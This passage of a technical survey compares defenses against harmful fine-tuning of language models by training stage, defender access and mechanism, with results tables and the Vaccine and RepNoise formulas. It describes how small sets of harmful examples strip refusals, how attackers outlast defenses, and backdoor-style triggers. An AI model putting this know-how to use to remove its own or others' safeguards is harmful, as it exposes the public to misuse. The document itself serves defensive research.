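# Classifying defenses against harmful fine-tuning by training stage and by who can deploy them

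## What harmful fine-tuning is and where a defender can act

Harmful fine-tuning is further training, deliberate or accidental, that makes a large language model comply with harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. This can happen when a developer lets customers train the model on their own examples or publishes the weights so that anyone can train it.

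A model goes through two rounds of training before customers use it. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the network's weights so that it better predicts each next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This produces the base model, which continues text fluently but has not been trained to refuse requests. The alignment run then first teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The simplest version trains it on harmful questions paired with refusals. Another common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that people prefer. The result is the chat model. Much of the research on this subject uses Meta's Llama-2-7B, a base model, and Llama-2-7B-chat, its chat version.

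Fine-tuning is more training on a smaller and more specific dataset. A tuning job, meaning one run of training on a customer's data, repeats a single update many times:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps, and $g(w_t)$ is the gradient of the loss on a small batch of examples. The loss is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. The formula is the same whether the example answers are helpful, harmful or refusals, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts safety training as a kind of fine-tuning.

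Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains a small update $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 32, a common setting, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers for that matrix, which makes the method cheap enough for a service with many customers.

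### How a tuning job undoes refusals

Five research groups reported the problem within about five weeks in October and November 2023, going by the dates in the survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Yang and colleagues needed only 100 malicious examples for their attack, Qi and colleagues found that benign data could also weaken refusals, and Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

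In what has since become a standard test case, a customer uploads 1,000 examples, of which 900 illustrate an ordinary task and 100 are harmful questions with harmful answers. This is the default setting in *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a defense of that name, and one of the tests in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026). In both papers, the Llama-2-7B base model was aligned and then fine-tuned with LoRA. The table shows their results without any defense. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to malicious test questions that a classifier flags as harmful, so lower is safer. The SST2 task is to label the sentiment of film reviews, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

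| Harmful examples among 1,000 | SST2: harmful score | SST2: task accuracy | GSM8K: harmful score | GSM8K: task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 81.54 | 2.05 | 12.23 |
| 50 | 21.90 | 91.74 | 10.68 | 11.83 |
| 100 | 33.70 | 93.12 | 15.59 | 11.43 |
| 150 | 49.30 | 92.66 | 19.06 | 10.90 |
| 200 | 61.70 | 92.89 | 23.94 | 10.90 |

Task accuracy gives almost no warning of harmful fine-tuning. On GSM8K it falls by less than a point with 100 harmful examples, and on SST2 it is higher than with clean data. *Booster* suggests this may be because the alignment run had left the model refusing even harmless questions. A customer who included harmful examples by accident and tested only the intended task would think the job had succeeded.

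The damage also varies considerably with the task and the model. With 10% harmful data on SST2, Huang and colleagues measured a harmful score of 64.3 for Gemma2-9B and 25.5 for Qwen2-7B. Adding benign data to the upload does not seem to reduce the damage. In their experiments, 200 harmful examples gave a score of 74.0 in a job of 2,000 examples and 61.7 in a job of 1,000. The larger job also gave the higher score with 50 and with 150 harmful examples. This may be because it takes more steps.

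To explain why this happens, the same group tracked the loss on harmful answers during tuning. Steps on harmful examples quickly lowered this loss, and also lowered it for harmful questions that were not in the tuning data. So the model learns something more general than 100 specific answers. Tuning on SST2 alone slightly raised the loss and left the harmful score nearly unchanged.

Benign data can be safe, as that last result suggests, but this depends on how the fine-tuning is done. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a paper on another defense, reports that LoRA tuning on GSM8K substantially weakened the refusals of two models, though less than direct harmful tuning did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most drastic change. Fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset raised the share of harmful test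 prompts that drew an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the share was 2.4% after tuning on the same 100 examples and 44.8% after tuning on 5,000.

In the full fine-tuning run, the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 68.6 to 55.0, which a customer might well notice. Still, the claim that benign data does less harm looks fair for small LoRA jobs but doubtful for full fine-tuning.

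Guo and colleagues also found that, on harmful prompts, the tuned model still had an internal signal for refusing, but its signal for complying had grown stronger. When they copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the tuned one, they recovered 96.9% of the safe model's margin in favor of refusing. On this evidence, tuning on a little benign data mostly changes which response is stronger at the output and leaves much of what the model had learned about harmful requests in place.

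### Who can change what

The customer's upload of 1,000 examples is one step in a process that starts long before it and continues after the tuning job ends. Four kinds of actor take part. A closed vendor trains a model, keeps its weights private and may offer fine-tuning on it. An open-weight developer trains a model and publishes the weights. An open-weight host fine-tunes or serves models whose weights another organization published. The customer supplies the data, and may also download published weights and tune them without a vendor or host.

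| Point in the chain | Closed vendor | Open-weight developer | Open-weight host | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | Selects and filters it | Selects and filters it | No control | No control |
| Base model | Trains it | Trains it | No control | No control |
| Chat model | Carries out the alignment run | Carries out the alignment run | Can only train the released model further | Same as the host, with a downloaded copy |
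| Customer data | Can filter it or add to it | No control | Can filter it or add to it | Writes it |
| Training loop | Sets loss, learning rate and length | No control | Sets loss, learning rate and length | Sets them only when tuning alone |
| Fine-tuned weights | Can edit them before use | No control | Can edit them before use | Can edit them only when tuning alone |
| Serving | Sets the system prompt, can filter answers | No control | Sets the system prompt, can filter answers | Sends prompts; controls the rest only when serving alone |

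An open-weight developer can act only until release, unless it also runs a hosting service, while a host can act only from release onward. The host has the weights but usually lacks the developer's data and training code. A defender that has only the weights is said to have weights-only access. The usual classification of defenses into alignment-stage, fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning methods matches the rows of this table but gives little information about its columns.

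In their survey, Huang and colleagues assume a defender who controls alignment, fine-tuning and deployment, as a closed vendor does. They treat published weights as a separate scenario, in which the defender controls only alignment. An open-weight host fits neither scenario because it controls fine-tuning and deployment but not alignment.

Where a defense is applied also affects its cost. A developer pays for a stronger alignment run once, while extra work during or after fine-tuning recurs with every customer.

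### Who the attacker is

In the survey's threat model for a hosted service, the customer controls only the uploaded data, and the provider sets the learning rate and everything else about the training. Some customers upload harmful examples on purpose, while others collect them by accident and cannot or do not check. Both are a concern for the provider because the tuned model runs on its servers and the harmful answers come from its own interface. Huang and colleagues also consider customers who poison a model to get the provider into legal trouble.

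An attacker who holds the weights can do far more. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, call this the white-box setting. The attacker can change the architecture, the loss or the way the model generates text, and is limited mainly by having too little compute to train a new model from scratch. The setting covers stolen weights as well as published ones. Li and colleagues describe another route, in which an attacker shares a poisoned LoRA update online for others to download.

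Researchers disagree about whether the white-box case is worth defending. Huang and colleagues doubt it because a person who tunes and deploys a model alone is responsible for what it does, and could always switch to another model that has no refusals left. Rosati and colleagues argue instead that a model is fundamentally unsafe if people can easily strip its safeguards. The responsibility argument settles who should answer for the harm, but it does little to stop a person who wants a capable model to write phishing messages, which is the example Rosati's group gives. The argument about substitutes is harder to rebut, at least while comparable models without refusals are freely available.

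### Two goals and how researchers measure them

A defense has to keep the tuned model safe and let the customer's task succeed. A service that rejected every upload would meet only the first requirement.

Researchers call the first goal resistance. Rosati and colleagues define it with a harm measure $f$ and a maximum acceptable level $\phi$ that the defender chooses. A defended model $M^*$ has strong resistance if

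$$f(M^*_{\theta[t]}, D_{\text{harmful}}) \le \phi \quad \text{for every training step } t,$$

where $\theta[t]$ denotes the weights after $t$ steps of training on the harmful data. Weak resistance asks only that the attacker need many steps to cross $\phi$, ideally more than the attacker can afford. Much depends on where the defender puts $\phi$. The stricter of their two proposals is the harm level of the safety-trained model before any attack. The looser one asks that the defended model end up less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, and they do not think it should count as a real defense. In the SST2 version of the 1,000-example case, any score below 33.7 would satisfy the looser test.

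The usual measure of resistance is the harmful score, but papers calculate it in different ways. Some report the share of answers that a classifier flags, as in the table of results above. Others have GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, or search the answers for set phrases. These scores are not comparable with one another. Huang and colleagues also found that a widely used classifier flagged 3.64% of harmless items and missed 7.71% of harmful ones, so a difference of one or two percentage points between low scores probably means little.

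The second goal is unchanged performance on the customer's task. It is measured by fine-tune accuracy, the tuned model's score on that task with and without the defense. For GSM8K, this is the share of correct final answers. Open-ended tasks need a rating or a comparison with reference texts. The survey calls this goal "stability". Rosati and colleagues call something close to it "trainability" and treat it as optional. They use "stability" for the general ability that a model keeps after the defense is applied and before any tuning. A defended model can keep its general ability but tune poorly on the customer's task, or the reverse.

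### Three datasets that defenses assume

Many defenses need data besides what the customer uploads. An alignment dataset pairs harmful questions with refusals to teach or reinforce refusing. A harmful dataset pairs harmful questions with harmful answers so the defender can simulate the attack and train the model against it. Some methods also use ordinary questions with ordinary answers, often called a proxy dataset, to keep the model generally useful while making harmful training harder.

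A host without the developer's private alignment data can assemble a substitute from public data. For example, the public dataset BeaverTails contains harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers, and the *Booster* experiments drew 5,000 examples of each kind from an enriched version of it. However, the host cannot know how closely the substitute matches the data from the original alignment run.

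The most doubtful assumption is that the defender's harmful dataset will resemble the attacker's. Researchers keep the two sets of examples separate, since a defense against known data would prove nothing, but in Huang and colleagues' tests both sets come from the same distribution. A real attacker could use data from a different one. Rosati and colleagues call for harder tests in which, for example, the defender prepares with toxic text and the attacker trains on harmful questions and answers. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their own method may protect less well when the attacker's data differs substantially from the defender's.

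## Three ways to sort the defenses: by stage, by access and by mechanism

Researchers have published dozens of defenses against harmful fine-tuning, and most papers sort them by when they act. Some researchers focus more on who can use a defense, and others on how it makes an attack fail. How researchers sort defenses affects which ones they study and what kind of attacker they test them against.

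### Sorting by when a defense acts

In their survey, Huang and colleagues present the classification by stage as new. They define an alignment-stage defense as one that changes only the alignment run, so that the model's refusals are more likely to survive later training. A fine-tuning-stage defense works during the customer's tuning job. The survey lists four ways to do this: keep the tuned model close to the original, mix refusal examples into the customer's data, change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), or filter harmful examples out of the upload. A post-fine-tuning defense tries to restore the tuned model's refusals, for example by removing the weights that seem most responsible for harmful answers.

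These stages make sense for a company that runs a fine-tuning service. Huang and colleagues rule out repeating the alignment run after every tuning job because alignment datasets are usually large, so doing this for each request would take too much computation. The provider's remaining options are to strengthen the model before tuning, intervene during the job, or repair the model afterward with less computation.

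Huang and colleagues also suggest that a defense's stage partly indicates which attacks it can withstand. Many alignment-stage defenses simulate an attack using the defender's own harmful dataset, so they should work best when the customer's data is openly harmful. Repairs should work after either harmful or benign tuning, because most of them make no assumption about which data caused the damage. Fine-tuning-stage defenses vary, since filters help mainly against harmful examples, while limits on how far the model drifts should help with benign data too.

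These conclusions are based on how the methods work. Huang and colleagues decline to draw them from published results, because many papers tested a defense only on harmful data or only on benign data, and the papers used different datasets. The split among fine-tuning-stage defenses also suggests that mechanism matters more than timing here.

An appendix to the survey explains why it studies hosted services, where one provider controls every stage, instead of people who tune a model themselves. Besides the arguments about responsibility and substitutes described earlier, the appendix argues that defense is very hard once the attacker has the weights, because the attacker can take larger training steps until the model stops refusing. In its extreme example, no defense in the released model could help, because the attacker takes a different model that doesn't refuse and claims to have tuned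 it from the developer's release.

That example is a problem only if the attacker wants to discredit the developer, which is the motive the survey gives for attacks on published weights. An attacker who wants a capable model for harmful purposes gains nothing from a false claim about its origin. The point about larger training steps applies to both kinds of attacker.

The same appendix includes advice on whether to start an experiment from a base model or a chat model. For fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning defenses, a chat model is simpler. But outsiders do not know exactly how Meta produced Llama-2-7B-chat, so a defense might work only because of some unknown step in that process. For alignment-stage defenses, Huang and colleagues think the base model is more reasonable, because every provider has to carry out an alignment run anyway and the experiment shows that the defense can be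 part of it. This is good advice for testing what a developer could do. It is less useful to an open-weight host, because a defense that works when built into an alignment run may not work when added to a finished chat model.

The current version of the survey adds a fourth category, pre-training defenses, although its statement of contributions still lists three. Examples include filtering harmful content out of the training corpus and using an optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) designed to make a model's abilities harder to disturb. The addition fits the survey's explanation that models can produce harmful answers because they learned from harmful text, and that alignment training only hides this. With this category included, the survey's hypothetical provider controls the whole process, from the pre-training data to the model's answers.

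Other researchers have adopted the classification. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a broad survey, uses the three original stages. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning-stage defense, uses all four. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) built *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for testing defenses from the three original stages, and demonstrated it with one defense from each. They too had a hosted service in mind, and they assumed that the platform keeps full control of the alignment data. They built it because results were hard to compare. Of 24 recent defenses, more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used.

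### Sorting by who can use a defense

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) keep the same three stages in *TAMPERBENCH* but ask which ones a defender can still use after a model's weights are published. They write that fine-tuning-stage and post-fine-tuning defenses "presuppose centralized control over fine-tuning". A company that runs a fine-tuning service has that control, but nobody has it over published weights, which people can copy, tune and pass on without oversight.

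An alignment-stage defense is already in the weights when someone downloads them, so it can still have an effect when the developer doesn't control the fine-tuning. It also works for hosted services, and a provider can combine it with defenses at later stages. Hossain and colleagues therefore consider alignment-stage defenses the most broadly applicable and focus their benchmark on them.

They consider the problem urgent because leading closed vendors have warned that their models may be approaching dangerous levels of capability, and the best open-weight models are only several months behind. They therefore test the worst case, in which an attacker with full access to the weights tries many training settings and keeps the most harmful result among those that lose no more than 10% of the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. All 21 models they tested, including some with built-in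 defenses, became highly harmful under at least one attack, so a defense that remains available after release may still be of little use.

The argument from access is convincing for a malicious downloader, who will not install a filter against their own data, but weaker for a careless one. Hossain and colleagues themselves distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer with harmless aims weakens the model's refusals by mistake. That developer has good reason to mix refusals into the training data or repair the model afterwards, and can do both without a central authority. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that fine-tuning-stage defenses often require curated data or provider control of the training pipeline. A careful downloader could get curated data.

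The argument needs two more qualifications. First, a released model that was trained on a filtered corpus also keeps whatever protection the filtering gives. Hossain and colleagues mention such methods as an alternative but do not focus on them. Second, outsiders can use alignment-stage defenses. Hossain and colleagues applied seven of them to downloaded weights of Llama-3-8B, its chat version and Qwen3-8B without the original developers' involvement, although the defenses mostly failed against strong attacks.

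Huang and colleagues also describe access in an appendix table that lists what attackers and defenders control in five scenarios. The table refers to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave whenever they appear in a prompt. On the defender's side, "inference" seems to mean control over the prompts that the model receives.

| Scenario | Attacker | Alignment run | Fine-tuning | Deployment | Inference |
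|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning service | Customer | Yes | Partial | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaking, or getting around refusals with prompts | User | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published weights | User | Yes | No | No | No |
| Published weights with a backdoor | Publisher | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted model with a backdoor | Publisher | No | No | No | Yes |

When the weights are published and the user is malicious, the defender controls only the alignment run, according to both the table and Hossain and colleagues. Huang and colleagues are therefore pessimistic about defense in this scenario and prefer to study hosted services, whereas Hossain and colleagues see a reason to work harder on alignment-stage defenses, the only kind left.

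No row combines malicious customers with an open-weight host's access, which covers the tuning and deployment stages but not alignment. The closest match is the row for published weights with a backdoor, where the defender has downloaded a model from an untrustworthy publisher and can train it further to remove the trigger. The access is similar but the threat is quite different, since this defender chooses all the training data while a host has to train on what customers upload. Huang and colleagues call defense in the backdoor scenario more realistic than defense against a malicious downloader, because the defender still decides which model to deploy. That reasoning would apply equally well to a host.

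Li and colleagues treat the need for access as a drawback and describe four levels of it, depending on whether the defender can see all the weights, only an added component such as a LoRA update, only the probabilities of the output words, or only the text. Methods that need less access are easier to deploy but usually worse at finding and repairing damage. A defender may also need other resources, such as an alignment dataset or matching base and chat versions of a model. If the dataset reflects a different idea of harm from the attacker's, the defense may fail or backfire.

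These levels measure how much of a model someone can see, whereas Hossain and colleagues are concerned with who controls its training. Everyone who downloads a model can see all of its weights, but downloading it doesn't let them control how others train their copies.

### Sorting by how the attack fails

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the attacker needs, a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable enough to be useful. A defense can try to prevent either the compliance or the usefulness. Blocking defenses, which the paper calls "anchoring", try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Self-destruction defenses let the harmful training go ahead but make it damage the model's general abilities, so the resulting model is harmful but not very useful.

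They sort 15 methods by main aim, counting 12 as blocking and three (CTRAP, SEAM and SDD) as self-destruction. Huang and colleagues also group these three together, in a "collapse trap" category within the alignment stage.

Zloczower and colleagues also sort the methods by how they represent a future attacker. Some train the model to keep refusing when its weights or internal activations shift by a limited amount. Others try to remove the information that harmful training would build on, or to link progress on harmful answers directly to worse performance on ordinary ones. The most flexible approach simulates the attack during the defender's own training:

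$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; D_{\text{harmful}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's current weights, and $\theta'$ is its weights after a short simulated attack with the harmful dataset. The alignment loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ keeps the model safe and useful before any attack. The penalty $R$ encodes what the defender wants to be true after the attack, and $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts.

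A method is a blocking defense if $R$ is high when the simulated attack has made progress on harmful answers, as in Booster. It is a self-destruction defense if $R$ is high when the attacked model still answers ordinary questions properly, as in CTRAP. These aims are opposite, but defenses with opposite aims can require much the same access. In both cases the defender needs the weights, a harmful dataset and a chance to train the model before the attacker does.

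Some defenses fit more than one category. SEAM is a self-destruction defense, but it also trains refusals and makes harmful answers harder to learn. Zloczower and colleagues list AntiDote in their table with the methods that prepare for a limited shift in the weights, but in their text they give it as an example of a defense that uses a simulated attack.

The best argument for sorting by mechanism is that it helps explain why defenses fail. Each of the 15 methods is designed for a limited attack, such as a shift of a certain size or a simulated attack of a few steps. The developer must choose a defense before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train, so preparing for a longer attack helps only until someone trains for longer still. Zloczower and colleagues tested this with six of the defenses, and in all 72 runs the defended model was more harmful at the end of the attack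 than at release. Sorting by stage would not have led anyone to expect this, because a label such as "alignment stage" does not indicate what kind of attack the defender prepared for.

The mechanism also determines what researchers should measure. For a self-destruction defense, they should measure the attacked model's capability as well as its harmful score, because the defense may still have worked if the score rises but the model becomes useless. Hossain and colleagues' limit on lost capability similarly takes the model's usefulness into account.

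Self-destruction could be awkward for a hosted service. If a customer accidentally included 100 harmful examples among 1,000, a self-destruction defense that worked as intended might return a broken model, which would be useless for harm but also useless to the customer. A blocking defense could in principle leave the customer with a working model. An open-weight developer worried mainly about malicious downloaders has less reason to care about the difference, although careless downloaders would have the same problem as the customer.

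This classification covers only what a defender can do before releasing the weights. The Antibody method, for example, changes the alignment run and later adjusts how much each customer example counts during the tuning job. Zloczower and colleagues classify only the first part, because the second requires the provider to control the tuning job. In effect, they sort defenses by access first and then by mechanism. Extending their scheme to later stages would probably take at least one more category, because a repair applied after tuning neither stops the model from learning harmful behavior nor makes that learning destructive.

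### Timing and the starting model

Li and colleagues also organize their survey by timing, with pre-tuning, during-tuning and post-tuning phases. But they treat a defense's timing as independent of the model's state, meaning whether the model entering a phase is a base model or a chat model. A defense used during tuning does not necessarily need a chat model. A post-tuning method needs a model that someone has already tuned, whether or not it was ever aligned.

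The defenses in Huang and colleagues' survey are consistent with this. Here is how 17 of its text-only defenses divide by the model that researchers started from:

| Stage | Started from a base model | Started from a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 4 |
| Post-fine-tuning | 4 | 2 |

No stage uses only one kind of model. Two of the five alignment-stage defenses (RepNoise and TAR) started from a chat model, contrary to the survey's advice. In the other two rows, when researchers started from a base model, they often aligned it themselves before testing the defense.

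The independence claim is about the model, though, not about who can deploy the defense. Someone without access to the original alignment run might be able to use a defense that works from a chat model, but could still lack the data or computing power it requires.

Researchers do not always agree on the timing either. Pure Tuning, Safe Testing (PTST) leaves out the safety prompt during tuning and restores it when the model answers users. BackdoorAlign adds a few refusal examples with a secret prefix to the customer's data, then attaches the same prefix to every later prompt. Huang and colleagues classify both as fine-tuning-stage defenses, while Li and colleagues put them in the pre-tuning phase. Both methods require control over the tuning job and the prompts that follow, as Li and colleagues point out for BackdoorAlign. An open-weight developer who took "pre-tuning" literally might wrongly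 expect to be able to apply these methods before release.

Latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model to behave well while something disturbs its internal activations, has been assigned to two different stages. Huang and colleagues call it a post-fine-tuning defense but note that it solves exactly the same optimization problem as Vaccine, an alignment-stage defense. Hossain and colleagues tested a LAT-trained chat model as an alignment-stage defense. The label seems to depend mostly on when someone applied the method.

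### Where the classifications disagree

It is unclear how reliably a defense's stage label indicates the access it requires. RepNoise and TAR are classed as alignment-stage defenses, which suggests that the defender needs the original alignment run, but both started from finished chat models. The post-fine-tuning category in Huang and colleagues' survey includes Panacea, which computes its repair during the tuning job, and security vectors, which the provider switches on for the job and off afterwards. Someone who received only the tuned model could not use either method as designed, although the label suggests that the tuned weights are enough. A few such exceptions would matter little for the classification by stage, but if they are common, a defender needs to check each method's access requirements separately.

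Another question is whether the defenses that remain in a model after release can withstand harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues argue for concentrating on alignment-stage defenses, but the current ones did badly in their own tests, so their argument depends on better ones being possible. If none can withstand an attacker who keeps training, Huang and colleagues' decision to focus on hosted services looks wise. Zloczower and colleagues' results mostly suggest that none can, but one defense kept harmfulness low throughout the attack on one of their four models.

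It is also unclear how many organizations resemble the single provider who controls everything. A closed vendor with a fine-tuning service comes close. Huang and colleagues name OpenAI and Mistral as companies that offer such services, but Mistral also publishes weights, and Hossain and colleagues tested two versions of Mistral-7B. Such a company can use defenses at every stage for customers of its service but cannot control training by people who download its models.

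## How defenses built in before fine-tuning work

Before release, a developer can prepare for harmful fine-tuning by filtering the pre-training corpus or by changing the alignment run. Filtering keeps the base model from learning dangerous material, while alignment-stage defenses work on a model that has already learned it.

### Filtering the pre-training corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models they trained from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted a model without the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. As a fairly harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), whose multiple-choice questions cover related expert topics such as virus genetics.

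Their filter began with a blocklist of terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. About 92% of the corpus contained fewer than two of these terms and needed no further check. A small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labeled documents, could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main corpus and 9.36% in the higher-quality material used at the end of pre-training. A weaker version used the classifier on that final material and removed only 4.96% of it. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

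The researchers then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the same 24,453 documents, in two passes. The models substantially resisted the attack throughout its about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Defenses applied after pre-training had withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One such defense, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual internal activity. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

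Most safety training probably hides knowledge without removing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. A model whose pretraining data was filtered has to learn the material for the first time, from data the attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much, since the attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That seems right for specialized biology, although an attacker who already had suitable documents would avoid most of that cost.

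Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in a prompt. When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. Adding circuit breaking blocked this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

A bigger limitation here is that filtering seems to work much less well on behavior than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, which did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests does not depend on any particular facts. If a filtered model were fine-tuned on the standard 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, it might therefore stop refusing as readily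 as any other model. It would give poor answers about viruses but could still write a convincing phishing message.

Only the organization that trains the base model can filter its corpus. After pre-training, each document's influence is spread across billions of weights, and deleting the document from the corpus does not change the finished model. Anyone else would have to repeat the pre-training to get a filtered model. Even for O'Brien and colleagues' small models, which are not competitive with others of their size, pre-training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack. Someone who downloads a model can still choose one whose developer filtered the data.

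### Training refusals to survive a disturbance

For the training that follows, Zloczower and colleagues reduce the 15 methods in their survey to four loss templates, which all build on the same alignment loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The safety term $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability term $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when it handles ordinary requests well. The template that covers Vaccine keeps the alignment loss low even when something disturbs the model:

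$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

The disturbance $\delta$ can be any change in the allowed set $\Delta$, and the developer trains against the worst one. The number $\lambda$ sets how much ordinary ability counts in the formula. The formula adds $\delta$ to the weights, but some methods apply it to the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

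*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) shifts a model's activations to imitate an effect observed in attacked models. Harmful fine-tuning had moved their activations on the original alignment questions, and had moved them further when the uploaded data contained more harmful examples. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the layer's output shifts by $\Delta W x$. A developer can therefore imitate future fine-tuning by shifting the outputs directly, without knowing what data a customer will upload.

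Vaccine's training problem is

$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\tilde{f}_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The alignment dataset has $N$ examples, each with a harmful question $x_i$ and a safe answer $y_i$. $\tilde{f}_{w,\epsilon}$ is the model with weights $w$ and a shift $\epsilon_l$ added to the output of every layer $l$. The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for all these shifts together, $\rho$ limits their total size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual prediction loss. The inner maximum finds the shifts that most increase the loss on the safe answers, and the outer minimum trains the weights so that the model still gives those answers under these shifts.

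Finding the exact worst shift would be slow, so Vaccine uses an approximation:

$$\epsilon_l = \rho \, \frac{\nabla_{e_l} \mathcal{L}}{\left\| \left( \nabla_{e_1} \mathcal{L}, \dots, \nabla_{e_L} \mathcal{L} \right) \right\|}$$

Here $e_l$ is the output of layer $l$, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss responds to a small change in that output. The denominator is the length of the vector formed by joining all the layers' gradients. If a two-layer network had gradients of lengths 3 and 4, the denominator would be 5, and with $\rho = 1$ the shifts would have sizes 0.6 and 0.8. The layer where a shift raises the loss more therefore gets the larger shift.

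Each update takes two passes through the network. The first pass computes the gradients and uses them to calculate the shifts. The second runs the same examples with the shifts in place and computes the gradient that updates the weights. The shifts exist only during this training, so the released model has the same structure as one trained without them.

The direction of the shift matters. When Huang and colleagues replaced the computed shift with random noise, one setting gave a harmful score of 56.0 and a task accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 49.0 and 93.6% for a computed shift with $\rho = 2$. Larger shifts protected better but reduced accuracy somewhat. Raising $\rho$ from 0.01 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 54.4 to 44.2 and the accuracy from 94.4% to 89.0%.

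Vaccine needs no examples of harmful answers, so it has the lightest data requirements of these methods. Zloczower and colleagues write that every defense they survey includes the capability term, but Vaccine's published objective uses only harmful questions and safe answers, so it doesn't quite match its template. The templates are useful summaries, but a method's original formula is a more reliable guide to the data it requires.

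*Targeted Vaccine* (2024) disturbs and trains only selected layers, choosing those where the gradient on harmful data is largest. This saves enough memory to run the defense for a 7-billion-weight model on a 24 GB consumer GPU. Vulnerability-aware alignment (VAA) disturbs the weights and puts more emphasis on whichever group of alignment examples the model currently handles worst. LoX does no training. It takes the change that safety alignment made to the weights and extends it further along its main directions.

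Vaccine's objective protects against shifts in the model's activations only up to size $\rho$. The customer's data and the length of the tuning job determine whether fine-tuning moves the activations further than that.

### Turning harmful representations into noise

Instead of practicing refusals under pressure, a developer can try to remove what harmful training would build on. Zloczower and colleagues' template for this is

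$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta; D_h).$$

The harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$ is low when the model predicts harmful answers well, so subtracting it rewards the model for predicting them badly. The term $R_{\text{purge}}$ is high when activations on the harmful dataset $D_h$ still contain useful structure. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part counts.

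Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed the main example, RepNoise, in *Representation Noising*. They started from the number of steps an attacker needs and modeled fine-tuning as a path from the released weights to weights that produce harmful answers. The chance of completing that path in a given time depends on the difference in loss between its two ends and on the gradients along it. The defender can choose only the starting point. Using a simplified version of this model, Rosati and colleagues argue that the best starting point is one where the activations carry as little information as possible about the harmful text.

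Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the average prediction loss on harmless examples, which protects the model's ordinary abilities. The term $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the average prediction loss on harmful answers, and training pushes it up. The noise term compares activations with random numbers:

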